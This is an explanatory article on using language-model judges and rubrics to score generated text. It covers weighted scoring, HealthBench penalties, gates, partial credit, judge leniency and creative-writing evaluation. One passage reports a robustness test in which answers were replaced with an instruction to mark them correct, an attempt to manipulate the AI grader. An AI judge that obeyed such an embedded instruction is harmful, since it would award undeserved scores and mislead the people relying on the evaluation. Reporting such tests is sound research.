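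The choice of judge can matter far more than the software's safeguards, such as graded examples and shuffled answer options. On the chatbot conversations, Rao and Callison-Burch found that Gemini-3-Flash matched the reference exactly in 60% of verdicts, GPT-5.4-nano in 51% and the much older LLaMA-3.1-8B in 19%. Removing the safeguards lowered these rates by 3.1, 2.7 and 0.2 percentage points, respectively.

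### A locked rubric and quoted evidence

A judge may interpret the same rubric differently from one output to the next, refer in its explanation to things that aren't in the text, or score more strictly or leniently than people do. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents RULERS, a three-stage system designed to address these problems.

1. A model turns the human rubric into a checklist with anchors and rules for evidence. The software saves this version with a digital fingerprint, which would reveal any later change, and uses it unmodified for every text.
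2. The judge marks each checklist item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cites evidence from the text. A program checks the citations where it can.
3. A statistical model, fitted to 200 texts that people have scored, converts the marks to the human scale.

In the second stage, the marks for each quality become a fraction:

fraction = sum of the item marks ÷ (2 × number of items)

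Marks of 2, 2, 1 and 1 give 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75, which is a 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. The third stage combines the qualities and matches the judge's score distribution to the human one. A text that ranks higher than 80% of the calibration texts gets the score at that point in the human ranking.

Hong and colleagues measured agreement with human scores on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the level expected by chance, and large misses count more than small ones. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, RULERS reached 0.71 on school essays, while the best of four other methods reached 0.56. On summaries, RULERS reached 0.40 and the best of the other methods reached 0.33.

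Those other methods had no access to the 200 human scores, though. When the researchers calibrated two of them in the same way, RULERS kept a clear lead on essays (0.71 against 0.55) but barely led on summaries (0.398 against 0.389). With only 100 human scores, it did worse than both on summaries. With two Llama models as judges, it also did worse on summaries than a simple, uncalibrated checklist method. For summaries, then, most of the benefit may come from calibrating against human scores.

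The evidence requirement on its own has weak support as a way to improve scores. Removing it lowered agreement by 0.02 to 0.05 across the four tasks, which is within the margin of error. A stronger reason for it is that a person can check a quotation much faster than an unsupported verdict.

Requiring the judge to quote the output doesn't prevent false credit by itself. "Unpaid clocks" occurs in Output C, so a judge could cite it as evidence of Vale's repair work, and a program that looks for the words would find them. The rule must also require that the quoted words state the fact when read alone by someone who has never seen the source. This would exclude "unpaid clocks" but allow "repaired clocks".

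### Whether judges follow the rubric

The work of writing a rubric is wasted if the judge ignores the criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians. For 1,000 conversations, a small model rewrote a criterion to mean the opposite, while the answer stayed the same. A judge that follows the criterion should then reverse its verdict, but the judge did so for 16.8% of the answers written by Gemma-7B and 32.2% of those written by Llama-3.1-8B.

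Both figures come from a single judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. Nearly all the verdicts that stayed the same were "not met" under both wordings, which suggests that the judge defaults to that answer. Some of these verdicts may have been correct. Suppose the criterion "states that Vale worked until dawn" becomes "states that Vale stopped before dawn". Output B gives no time, so it fails both versions, and a perfect judge would return "not met" both times. The researchers inspected the rewritten criteria by hand but counted every unchanged verdict as a failure.

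The result of the other experiment is harder to dismiss. A small model wrote two answers to the same question, one meant to satisfy the criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge gave the right pair of verdicts in 37.7% of 493 cases, reversed them in 17.8%, and gave both answers the same verdict in the rest. Some of the answers may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended, but most probably did.

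Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the wording of the criteria, without showing it any answers. Its balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, where guessing gives 0.5. Such a classifier can beat guessing even when the judge reads every answer carefully, because some requirements are harder to meet than others. If few answers state an exact dose, for example, it can learn to predict "not met" for criteria about doses.

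Results from a 7-billion-parameter model can show that this failure exists, but not how common it is in stronger judges. RubricBench provides better evidence on that. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers, and the judge has to pick the one that people preferred. Zhang and colleagues changed only the rubric, keeping the judge and prompt the same. GPT-5.1 chose correctly 54.6% of the time with a rubric it had written itself and 82.9% of the time with one written by a human, which means it was not ignoring the rubric's content.

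Even so, the best judges stayed near 85% with human rubrics, and their written reasoning shows some of the causes. In one case the rubric required a complete piece of replacement code. The judge noted that the second answer didn't provide one, then chose that answer for its better explanation. In another, both answers met every item, and the judge broke the tie with a criterion that wasn't in the rubric. Using ordinary code to compute the total from the verdicts, as Autorubric does, prevents the first kind of error but can't correct a wrong verdict.

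### Rubrics written by people and by models

Writing criteria for every source takes a lot of work, so many evaluators have a model do it. The main argument against this is RubricBench's finding that, across seven judges, human rubrics beat the judge's own by 22 to 28 percentage points. The 27% gain that Chen and colleagues quote in their survey comes from these results.

The model-written lists were often long, but they left out between 46% and 74% of the human criteria, depending on the method, and more than half of their items matched nothing on the human list. As the judge, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75% accuracy with two randomly chosen human items, but stayed around 57% with model-written rubrics, however many it generated.

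A bad rubric can reverse a verdict. In one example, a user asks what the savings on 120,000 will be after 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric rewards an answer that asks for the rate. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so it rewards an answer that makes up a rate of 3% and penalises the one that asks for the rate.

But Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose hard pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, so the gap on ordinary outputs is probably smaller. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), models trained on human rubrics scored only about two points higher than models trained on rubrics written by o3-mini (61.0 against 58.8 on one set of tasks, 39.2 against 37.1 on another). In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), rubrics from one automatic method won 70% of their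 comparisons, while human-written rubrics won 28%.

A rubric's length is a poor guide to its quality. In one dataset in *Rubricon* (2026), experts wrote an average of 7.4 criteria per task, while six automatic methods wrote between 9 and 27. A bad rubric can also be worse than none. Chen and colleagues cite a test in which carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9%.

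*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) used a framework called GER-Eval to test whether one model's rubric works for another. Models of the GPT-4o generation wrote criteria and then applied each other's. On chatbot dialogues, judges using Llama's criteria agreed well, with agreement between 0.73 and 0.81, where 1 is perfect. With GPT-4o's criteria, agreement varied more, from 0.40 to 0.78. On summaries of biomedical papers, agreement stayed below 0.2 for every criterion, whichever model had written it.

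Siro and colleagues conclude that each model has its own "evaluation dialect". The task may explain this as much as the rubrics do, because even with human-written criteria, the judges' scores for the same summaries had a correlation of at most 0.3 with human scores. The paper's description of the scoring prompt doesn't mention the source article. If the judges worked without it, they could hardly have agreed about accuracy or coverage.

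Skalnes and colleagues tested whether editing an answer to satisfy a generated rubric also helps it meet expert criteria. They used GPT-5.6-Terra's answers to 105 HealthBench questions, and three other models each wrote a rubric for every question. GPT-5.6-Terra then edited its answers to pass every generated criterion. With rubrics by Opus-5, the edited answers met a net 11% of the expert criteria they had failed before. Rubrics by Qwen3.8-27B and Deepseek-V4-Flash produced no reliable gain.

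Editing answers to fail the generated rubrics had a much stronger effect on expert scores. When GPT-5.6-Terra did this to its own answers, they lost 55% to 70% of the expert criteria they had previously met. The expert list is an incomplete measure of quality too, and editing answers to pass it did little for their scores on the generated lists either. The two kinds of list seem to overlap on the basics and differ on what would make a decent answer better. For the lighthouse example, a model-written rubric would probably be enough to catch a summary that failed to convey the story, but a person should write the items used to choose between two good summaries.

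## Adding up points and giving partial credit

When the judge has marked every criterion, the evaluator still needs a rule for turning the marks into a total. The usual one is a weighted sum. *LifeSearch* (2026), which tests AI systems that write research reports, uses this version for yes-or-no criteria:

score = sum of (weight × verdict) ÷ sum of all weights

The verdict is 1 if the output meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Output B scored 0.5 when the four lighthouse facts had equal weights. If the evaluator decides that K3, Vale's night at the lamp, matters three times as much as each of the others, B's score rises to 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67.

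A criterion's assigned weight may differ from its actual influence on the total score. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) deals with judges that give each criterion a graded score. If scores on one criterion run from 0.1 to 0.9 and those on another only from 0.4 to 0.6, the first can change the total four times as much, even with equal weights. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) adds that equal weights give an uncertain verdict on tone as much influence as a nearly certain one on length. Better weights may not help much, though. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed, changed how the verdicts were combined, and found no consistent improvement. Improving the criteria themselves is probably a better use of an evaluator's time.

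### HealthBench and negative points

HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 medical conversations, adds penalties to the weighted sum. Physicians gave each criterion a value between −10 and +10 points. Criteria with negative values describe faults, so an answer that meets one loses points.

score = points for all criteria met, including negative ones ÷ sum of the positive points available

GPT-4.1 does the grading. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that in HealthBench's own validation, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians at least as well as the average physician did in five of seven themes.

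Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give an example from a test of their company's medical assistant. A user asks about a haemophilia patient whose blood pressure keeps falling after a joint bleed. The rubric has four criteria:

- tells the user to call for help in the first sentence or two (+10)
- fails to direct the user to emergency help (−10)
- mentions fluid resuscitation (+7)
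- gives a specific dose for the clotting factor (+8)

The assistant mentioned fluids but gave no dose and never told the user to call for help. It earned 7 − 10 = −3 of 25 points, or −0.12. With a call for help it would have earned 17 points, or 0.68. The difference is 20 points because one criterion awards 10 for the call and another deducts 10 for its absence. Counting the omission twice may be right in an emergency, but a rubric's author can easily do it by accident. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, told their rubric writers never to penalise one error under two criteria.

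Evaluators handle negative scores in different ways. Ravichandran and colleagues raise each one to 0. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) lets a single conversation score below 0. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes HealthBench Professional, a newer version in which only the final average has a floor. If one answer scores 0.5 and another −0.5, the average is 0.25 under the first method and 0 under the other two.

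*Beyond Fluency* (2026), a test of Saudi dialect and culture, keeps negative scores because, it argues, a wrong answer with added fabrications is misleading, which is worse than unhelpful. *NPCBench* (2026), a test on throat cancer care, deducts two points for a major error and one for a minor error, but never scores a ten-point item below zero. An otherwise perfect answer with five major errors therefore scores 0, and a sixth doesn't lower the score.

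Penalties only work for errors that somebody foresaw. In a diagnosis-coding task from *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), an answer gave the external cause of an injury as the main diagnosis, which the coding rules forbid. The answer still met all four criteria, because the rubric only required the code to appear somewhere.

The judge also has to detect the error. Abdoli and colleagues had native speakers read each answer and write penalties for the errors it contained, so a perfect judge would have applied every one. Four of the five judges scored the answers too high on average, by 2.0% to 6.6%, while GPT-5.4 scored them 1.1% too low. Only one person graded each answer, so some of these differences may come from that person's strictness.

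A penalty for contradictions lowers the score of Output A, where "midnight" is wrong, but doesn't affect Output C, which is nonsense and makes no claims to penalize.

### Gates and minimum scores

Adding up points lets strength on one criterion offset failure on another. A summary that conveys K1, K2 and K4 gets 0.75 even though it leaves out the night at the lamp, which is the point of the story. A gate prevents this by requiring one condition to be met before any other points count. If the gate is "conveys that Vale turned the lamp by hand", this summary gets 0. Some tests make every criterion a gate. For example, PhysicianBench, one of the tests that *InclusionMed* reports on, counts a case as a success only if the answer passes every checkpoint.

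Applying gates in ordinary code is better than describing them in the prompt and hoping the judge follows them. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) has the language model judge the criteria while a fixed program applies the gates and calculates the total. On four datasets, this method exactly matched the reference scores more often than either a weighted sum or a single overall mark from the judge. The result is compatible with the finding that reweighting achieves little, because new weights still allow one criterion to make up for another, which a gate prevents.

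A milder method is to set a minimum score. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, call HealthBench's scoring "compensatory" and propose an alternative for their 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. An answer needs to meet at least ten to get any credit:

score = (criteria met − 9) ÷ 21, or 0 if the answer meets fewer than ten

The researchers chose a minimum of ten criteria because physicians' answers to 285 of the cases met an average of 10.2. Across eleven models, the average share of criteria met ranged from 39.6% to 52.1%, but the new scores ranged from 17.8% to 32.9%. The researchers take this drop as a sign that many answers earn scattered points without reaching the minimum.

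But most of the drop comes from the formula. The best model met 15.6 criteria on average. If each answer had met exactly that many, all of them would have been well above the minimum, but the model would still have scored only 31.6%, close to its actual score of 32.9%.

Another of their results is better evidence that adding up points can overstate an answer's quality. The models met 60.2% of the generic criteria, such as those for disclaimers and polite communication, but only 38.8% of those about the medical content of the case. In about half of the cases, an answer could pass on generic points alone, but only about 1% of the passing answers in those cases had no case-specific content.

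With a minimum score, an answer that falls just short gets the same 0 as a blank page. Of the 27,500 answers, 2,608 met eight or nine criteria and scored 0. Whether an answer reaches the minimum also depends on how strict the judge is. In a comparison on 250 cases, GPT-5.1 judged 36.9% of the criteria to be met, while two groups of physicians put the figure at 51.0% and 54.3%. The minimum is based on physicians' marks, so a stricter judge will fail some answers that the physicians would have passed.

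### The case for partial credit

An evaluator who gives credit only when an output includes every fact will score Output B the same as an empty page. Partial credit distinguishes the two, as well as a summary with one fact from a summary with three. This matters most when all the outputs are weak, as they often are in early versions of a system.

Partial credit is also useful in training. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *RUBRICEVAL* that it gives a model finer feedback than a single verdict. Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain why this can matter in their survey, *Checking the Checkers*. One common training method has the model write several answers to the same prompt and compares their scores. If every answer gets 0, the scores don't differ, so the model learns nothing from that prompt.

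Some rubrics give half marks within a criterion. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) gives 1 for a criterion met, 0.5 for one partly met, 0 for an omission and −0.5 for an error. One answer met one of seven criteria, partly met three and omitted three, so it scored 2.5 ÷ 7, or 35.7%. Three fifths of that score came from half marks. The score is only as reliable as the judge's ability to tell "partly met" from "not met", and an output like C scores too high when the judge mistakes "not met" for "partly met".

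### How nonsense can beat an accurate summary

Suppose the lighthouse rubric gets a fifth criterion, K5, for the theme "the keeper's skill still mattered after automation". Each criterion is worth 0 to 2 points. The table compares Output B with Output C, the nonsense text about salt gears and unpaid clocks.

| Criterion | Output B | Output C, generous judge | Output C, statement required |
|---|---|---|---|
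| K1: automation in 1988 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| K2: clock repairs | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| K3: lamp turned by hand in 2003 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| K4: road named after her | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| K5: her skill still mattered | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total out of 10 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

Output B conveys two facts accurately but gets nothing for the theme because it never identifies Vale as the keeper, so it scores 4. The generous judge gives Output C one point of partial credit each for "unpaid clocks", the dawn that is a hand, and the road that swallows its keeper. After finding these hints, the judge can easily read the whole text as a lament for a lost craft and add two points for the theme. Output C would then score 5, although it is nonsense and Output B is an accurate partial summary.

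A minimum score makes this worse. If outputs need five points to pass, C passes and B fails. Requiring at least one fact to earn the full 2 points would stop C here, but C would pass if the judge rounded one of its hints up to 2.

K5 is the riskiest criterion because it is so broad. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) had several Qwen judges compare physicians' answers with deliberately bad ones that a model had written to fit the criteria for unrelated questions. With broad criteria, the judges often marked both answers as satisfactory, so there were many ties. Criteria written for the specific question were better at separating the physicians' answers from the bad ones.

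### Requiring a statement that can be quoted

If the judge must support every point with a quotation that conveys the fact on its own, Output C drops to 0 because it contains no such phrase. Output B keeps its four points because it states both of its facts outright.

An experiment in *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) suggests why judges need such a rule. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 medical answers that had earned credit, deleting everything that satisfied one criterion but keeping the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for that criterion in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted the generic statements instead, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%, so the judges were not ignoring the relevant content altogether. Both judges are small models, and some deletions may have left traces of the answer, but many deletions would have to be faulty to explain rates as high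 as 82.0% and 69.8%.

Fan and Yoon respond by having the judge give three marks per criterion, each from 0 to 1. One is for satisfying the requirement, one for containing the required information, and one for support from evidence. Only the lowest mark counts:

criterion score = minimum of (satisfaction, coverage, support)

This sets a criterion's score to 0 if the judge finds that the output lacks the relevant information. A judge might give "unpaid clocks" 0.5 for satisfying K2, but the score is 0 if it also finds that the output contains no information about repairs. The judge could still be generous with all three marks, so the training setup also uses a separate small model, which has to answer multiple-choice questions from the output alone.

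The quotation rule has a cost for good figurative writing. The earlier retelling in which the dead lamp "borrowed Ines Vale's arms" would still earn its points for K3. Themes are more difficult. Take this invented version:

> "After 1988 the light no longer needed Ines Vale. Then the power failed one night in 2003, and hers was the only light until dawn."

Most readers will infer from the contrast between the two sentences that her skill still mattered, but neither sentence states it. A strict judge gives 0 for K5, so the retelling loses two of ten points for something it does well. The evaluator could let the judge quote both sentences and explain the connection, but then the judge could explain a connection in Output C too. It seems safer to keep the rule for K1 to K4 and report the theme as a separate score, so that a generous reading of the theme can't make up for missing facts.

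### How small errors accumulate

Even occasional false credit can give a worthless output points. Suppose an output meets none of ten yes-or-no criteria, and the judge has a false-credit rate of 0.2, meaning that it wrongly marks one in five unmet criteria as met. The output will get 10 × 0.2 = 2 points on average. If the errors are independent, the chance that it gets no points is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so it has an 89% chance of getting at least one.

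Errors on different criteria are unlikely to be independent, because a judge that accepts one phrase as metaphor will probably accept others. If the errors were completely dependent, the judge would give all ten points or none, depending on whether it read the whole output generously or strictly.

| | Independent errors | All ten errors together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected points | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of at least one point | 89% | 20% |
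| Chance of five or more points | 3% | 20% |

The expected total is the same however the errors cluster, because it is the sum of ten chances of 0.2. The chance of at least one point falls because clustered errors give a few outputs very high scores and leave the rest with nothing. A minimum of five points would therefore stop nearly all worthless outputs if errors were independent, but would let a fifth of those outputs through with full marks if errors always occurred together.

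A wrong-acceptance rate of 0.2 is realistic for a weak judge. Gupta and Joshi cite *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which measured a weak judge against a panel of stronger models and found wrong-acceptance rates of 10.3% on medical rubrics and 19.8% on science rubrics. Wrong rejections were rarer, at 6.8% and 4.4%. At the science rates, with ten criteria worth a point each, a worthless output would score 2.0 on average, an output that meets four criteria would score 5.0, and a perfect one would score 9.6. The worst outputs gain the most, which narrows the gap between bad and good. Evaluators can estimate their own judge's rate by having it score control texts whose correct scores are known.

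Stronger judges also make mistakes on difficult criteria. Pan and colleagues collected 1,452 verdicts on which four other judges had disagreed. GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 56% on these, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 85%. GPT-4o reached 84% on easier verdicts.

Such errors can change totals substantially. GPT-4o gave one set of answers a total of 80%, while GPT-5.1 gave the same answers 55%. Judging each criterion in a separate request, with reasons before the verdict, narrowed the range across three judges from 25 points to 12.

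### Leniency towards partly correct answers

Judges can also be too generous after they have found the mistake. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four models mark 224 real answers from high-school maths exams, with reference solutions and a marking scheme. In one answer, the student made an error while simplifying a function and used the wrong function for the rest of the work. Gemini 3 Pro called this a "Major Error" but still gave 11 of 14 points, mostly for the later steps. The expert had given 2. In another, the model pointed out that the student had checked only the first few terms of a sequence and had added up a series incorrectly, but it gave 10 points where the expert had given 5. Mao and colleagues conclude that the model had less trouble finding errors than deciding how many points to deduct for them.

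No judge matched the expert's score on more than 38% of the answers, and the judges missed by two points or more on 26% to 49%, depending on the judge. A second human grader, who marked 50 of the answers, matched the expert on 82% of them and never missed by two points. These figures include harsh marks as well as generous ones. But in 64 large disagreements involving Gemini 3 Pro, the most common problem, with 26 cases, was misjudging how many points an error should lose, often because the model gave undeserved credit for later work. When told to verify the solution before scoring, the model had more large misses, with their share rising from 29% to 35%.

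More score levels also make a judge's task harder. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5-72B mark short science answers that experts had already labelled. The model agreed with the experts 76% of the time when the only labels were correct and incorrect, and 57% of the time when there were five labels, with three labels falling in between. Some of this decline is inevitable, since five labels offer more ways to be wrong, but agreement corrected for chance also fell, from 0.51 to 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

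The five labels do not form an ordered scale, because they include categories such as "contradictory" and "irrelevant". The model's mistakes are still relevant to partial credit, because it often labelled irrelevant answers "partially correct". Output C gets its single points in the same way. Running the model ten times and keeping only the labels on which nearly all the runs agreed raised accuracy on the five-label task from 59% to 64%, but left almost half the answers without a grade.

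Both studies concern students' answers, not summaries or stories. Judges may do better on generated text. When Mao and colleagues repeated their test with solutions written by language models, Gemini 3 Pro's share of large misses fell from 29% to 13%. Deng and colleagues also tested crude attempts to get undeserved credit by replacing students' answers with fixed phrases, such as "I don't know" or an instruction to mark the answer correct. Qwen 2.5-72B rejected more than 90% of them.

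## Judging literary and creative quality

A grader can use the source to check whether Vale turned the lamp until dawn or until midnight, but not to judge whether a retelling is original, has a distinctive voice, surprises readers or moves them. Readers' responses are the nearest thing to a right answer on these criteria, so researchers test a judge by comparing its scores with people's ratings. The result depends on which people they asked and how much those people agreed.

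### Keeping fidelity and quality apart

A retelling can be dull, or it can get the story wrong, and neither failure implies the other. Here is one more invented output:

> Output D: "When the storm put out the light at Carrow Point, Ines Vale did not climb the tower. She sat among her clocks until dawn and let the dark come in."

This is better written than Output B, which reports two facts in two flat sentences, but it denies the central event of the source. A rubric that separates the two kinds of merit could look like this:

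| Score | Criteria | What the judge receives | Standard for checking the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | K1 to K4, and any contradictions | the output with the key facts, then its claims with the source | the source |
| Quality | originality, voice, surprise, emotional effect | the output alone | ratings from the intended readers |

Suppose the fidelity score adds one point for each key fact and subtracts one for each contradiction, with a minimum of 0, and a reader scores quality from 0 to 4. Output B gets 2 for fidelity and perhaps 1 for quality, while Output D gets 0 and perhaps 3. Both total 3 out of 8. The total doesn't show that B needs livelier prose and D needs a different plot. A system could also become more eloquent and less accurate from one version to the next while its average total stayed the same.

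An evaluator who needs a single ranking can set a minimum standard for fidelity and rank the outputs that meet it by quality. The standard might be conveying at least three of the four facts and contradicting nothing. This also excludes nonsense like Output C, however poetic the judge finds it.

If the quality judge isn't shown the source, a retelling that copies the source's sentences will look as original as the source does, so a program should measure the overlap between the two texts.

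Scoring several aspects of quality separately may add little information. Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024), in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, collected ratings of five-sentence stories written by about 60 people and 60 language models. When Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 acted as judges, their average ratings for creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness correlated with one another at 0.92 to 0.99, so the four scores carried hardly more information than one. Untrained human readers distinguished the qualities better, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.74.

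### Two hundred stories, rated blind

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared a language model judge with human readers on 200 short stories. Half came from WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories in response to each other's ideas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the other 100, 20 each. The judge was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that had written none of the stories.

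The 115 readers and the judge rated stories from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions, without knowing who wrote the stories. The judge scored each dimension in a separate request, because its scores tended to rise and fall together in early trials that covered all the dimensions in a single request. The table gives the average ratings.

| Dimension | Readers, human stories | Readers, model stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, model stories |
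|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Effectiveness | 3.32 | 3.48 | 4.61 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Flexibility | 3.04 | 3.23 | 4.34 | 4.98 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |
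| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

Readers found the two sets of stories largely alike. Only the differences in authenticity and elaboration were statistically significant, and both favoured the model-written stories. The judge preferred them on all 11 dimensions.

Its scores also show a ceiling effect, meaning that so many texts get the top mark that the scale can't show which are better. Every model-written story got 5.00 on six dimensions, including creativity, so the judge couldn't rank those stories or the five models that wrote them. The ceiling can also make a preference look weak. The creativity gap between model-written and human-written stories is only 0.10, but no story could score above 5, and most of the human-written ones must also have scored 5.

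The prompt may be partly responsible. Readers used a scale from "poor" to "excellent", while the judge was told to give a 5 only for clear and strong evidence of the quality. A competent story can show clear evidence of creativity without being excellent. The judge's template also has a slot for the story but none for the idea it responded to, although "usefulness" depends on whether the two fit. If the judge never saw that idea, it lacked information it needed, like a judge checking faithfulness without the source.

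Tutone and colleagues could test whether the judge ranked the human-written stories as readers did, because its scores for those stories varied more. The rank correlation was highest for elaboration, at 0.31, which depends partly on length and detail. It was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The judge's creativity scores correlated most strongly with its elaboration scores, whereas readers' creativity ratings correlated with their ratings of novelty, originality, surprise and value.

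Formulas did no better. Scores from the Creativity Index, which measures how little of a text's wording already appears on the web, had almost no correlation (0.07) with readers' creativity ratings.

These results come from a single judge, a 2024 model, and the human averages are noisy because each story had only 2.2 readers on average. Translation may also have affected those averages. Most of the readers were native Italian speakers and could read every story in Italian, but Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human-written ones. Anyone who read in Italian was therefore comparing model-written prose with a model's translation of human prose, which may be one reason the two sets seemed so alike.

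### Research papers, film plots and school essays

*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of only 0.159 between human scores and those of a language-model judge, and 0.234 for the best judge, but the scores were for research papers rather than stories. Reviewers for a machine-learning conference had scored each paper's contribution to its field, and the judge scored the same quality from the introduction alone. The reviewers had the whole paper, which may explain some of the disagreement.

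In their test on film plots, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored human work higher, whereas the Llama judge had favoured model-written stories. Claude gave 150 plots by people an average of 2.69 out of 5 and 150 plots by models 2.02. The researchers also tested a stricter rule that counted a plot as creative only if it scored at least 4 for both logic and originality. Three of the 300 plots passed, all by people, and the judge's accuracy was 51%, about the same as guessing. That figure reflects the high threshold as much as the model's judgement. It also depends on the researchers' debatable decision to label every human plot creative and every model plot uncreative.

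In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 write 20 Estonian school-leaving essays and then grade them in separate requests. Nineteen got the maximum of 27 points, and the other got 26. Human graders gave 764 student essays from a trial exam an average of 13.95.

About four points of that 13-point gap come from the grader's leniency, since GPT-4.1 gave the same student essays an average of 18.2. The other nine are harder to explain, because GPT-4.1 had a version of the rubric as a writing guide and some students hadn't taken the trial exam seriously. No person graded GPT-4.1's 20 essays, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap comes from better writing and how much from the model scoring its own work more generously.

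The study's main results are more favourable to model graders. On essays by younger pupils, GPT-4o's totals differed from the mean of two human graders by 2.66 points on average, and 67% of them fell within the range of the human marks. GPT-4.1 did nearly as well on these essays (2.94 points and 64%), but it couldn't rank its own essays because it gave almost all of them the top mark.

### Choosing the better story

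Some of the most favourable evidence for judges comes from tests of choosing between stories. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used 2,480 pairs of stories from WritingPrompts and asked judges which story in each pair received more upvotes. The researchers balanced the pairs for length, because the more popular story was usually longer, and chose pairs in which the more popular story had been online for less time. Guessing would be right half the time. The best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was right 73% of the time, while two small open models managed 58% and 60%. Small models that the researchers trained on 43,827 other pairs reached 78%.

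That is good evidence that a judge can learn something about what readers enjoy. But upvotes measure popularity on one forum, and people wrote all of these stories, so the test can't show whether the judge prefers model-written text.

A further experiment used new stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. For each of 40 prompts, the trained judge picked the best and worst of 64 stories, and people then compared the two. They chose the judge's favourite 57% of the time and the other story 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. The trained judge's preferences carried over to new material, but 57% is modest for a comparison between its top and bottom choices from 64 stories.

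*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task, in which the judge must pick the preferred story from four, so guessing gives 25%. GPT-4o was right 66.3% of the time. A much smaller model, trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories, reached 75.0%. However, most of the stories were ranked by four language models before people checked the results, so a judge could score higher by sharing those models' preferences.

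The trained judge beat GPT-4o by 15 percentage points (78.8% against 63.7%) when the stories differed mainly in creativity, but by only 1.5 points (69.1% against 67.6%) when they differed mainly in relevance, meaning how well a story fits its premise. This is another reason to keep fidelity separate, since training a judge on readers' preferences may do little to help it tell whether a story follows its brief.

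### Who the judge thinks wrote it

Self-preference, strictly defined, is a judge's bias towards its own writing. The Estonian experiment might involve it, but the Llama judge had written none of the stories it favoured, so its bias was towards model-written text in general. Xia and colleagues found the same bias in existing reward models, which are trained to score text.

One possible explanation is that judges prefer text they find easy to predict. The Llama judge gave somewhat lower scores to stories it found less predictable. But *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) suggests that a judge's preferences don't simply follow its own writing style. Post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, made models' writing more predictable but barely shifted their preferences towards predictable writing.

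Labels can push a judge in the other direction. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) used 30 retellings, in English translation, from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version of each, and 556 people and 13 language models then chose which version better matched the style. Some saw no labels, some correct labels, and some labels that swapped the authors.

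| Labels | People who chose GPT-4's version | Models that chose GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

People chose GPT-4's text 13.7 percentage points more often when it was labeled human-written rather than AI-generated, and models chose it 34.3 points more often. All 13 models had this bias, and it remained when the labels were simply "AI-authored" and "Human-authored".

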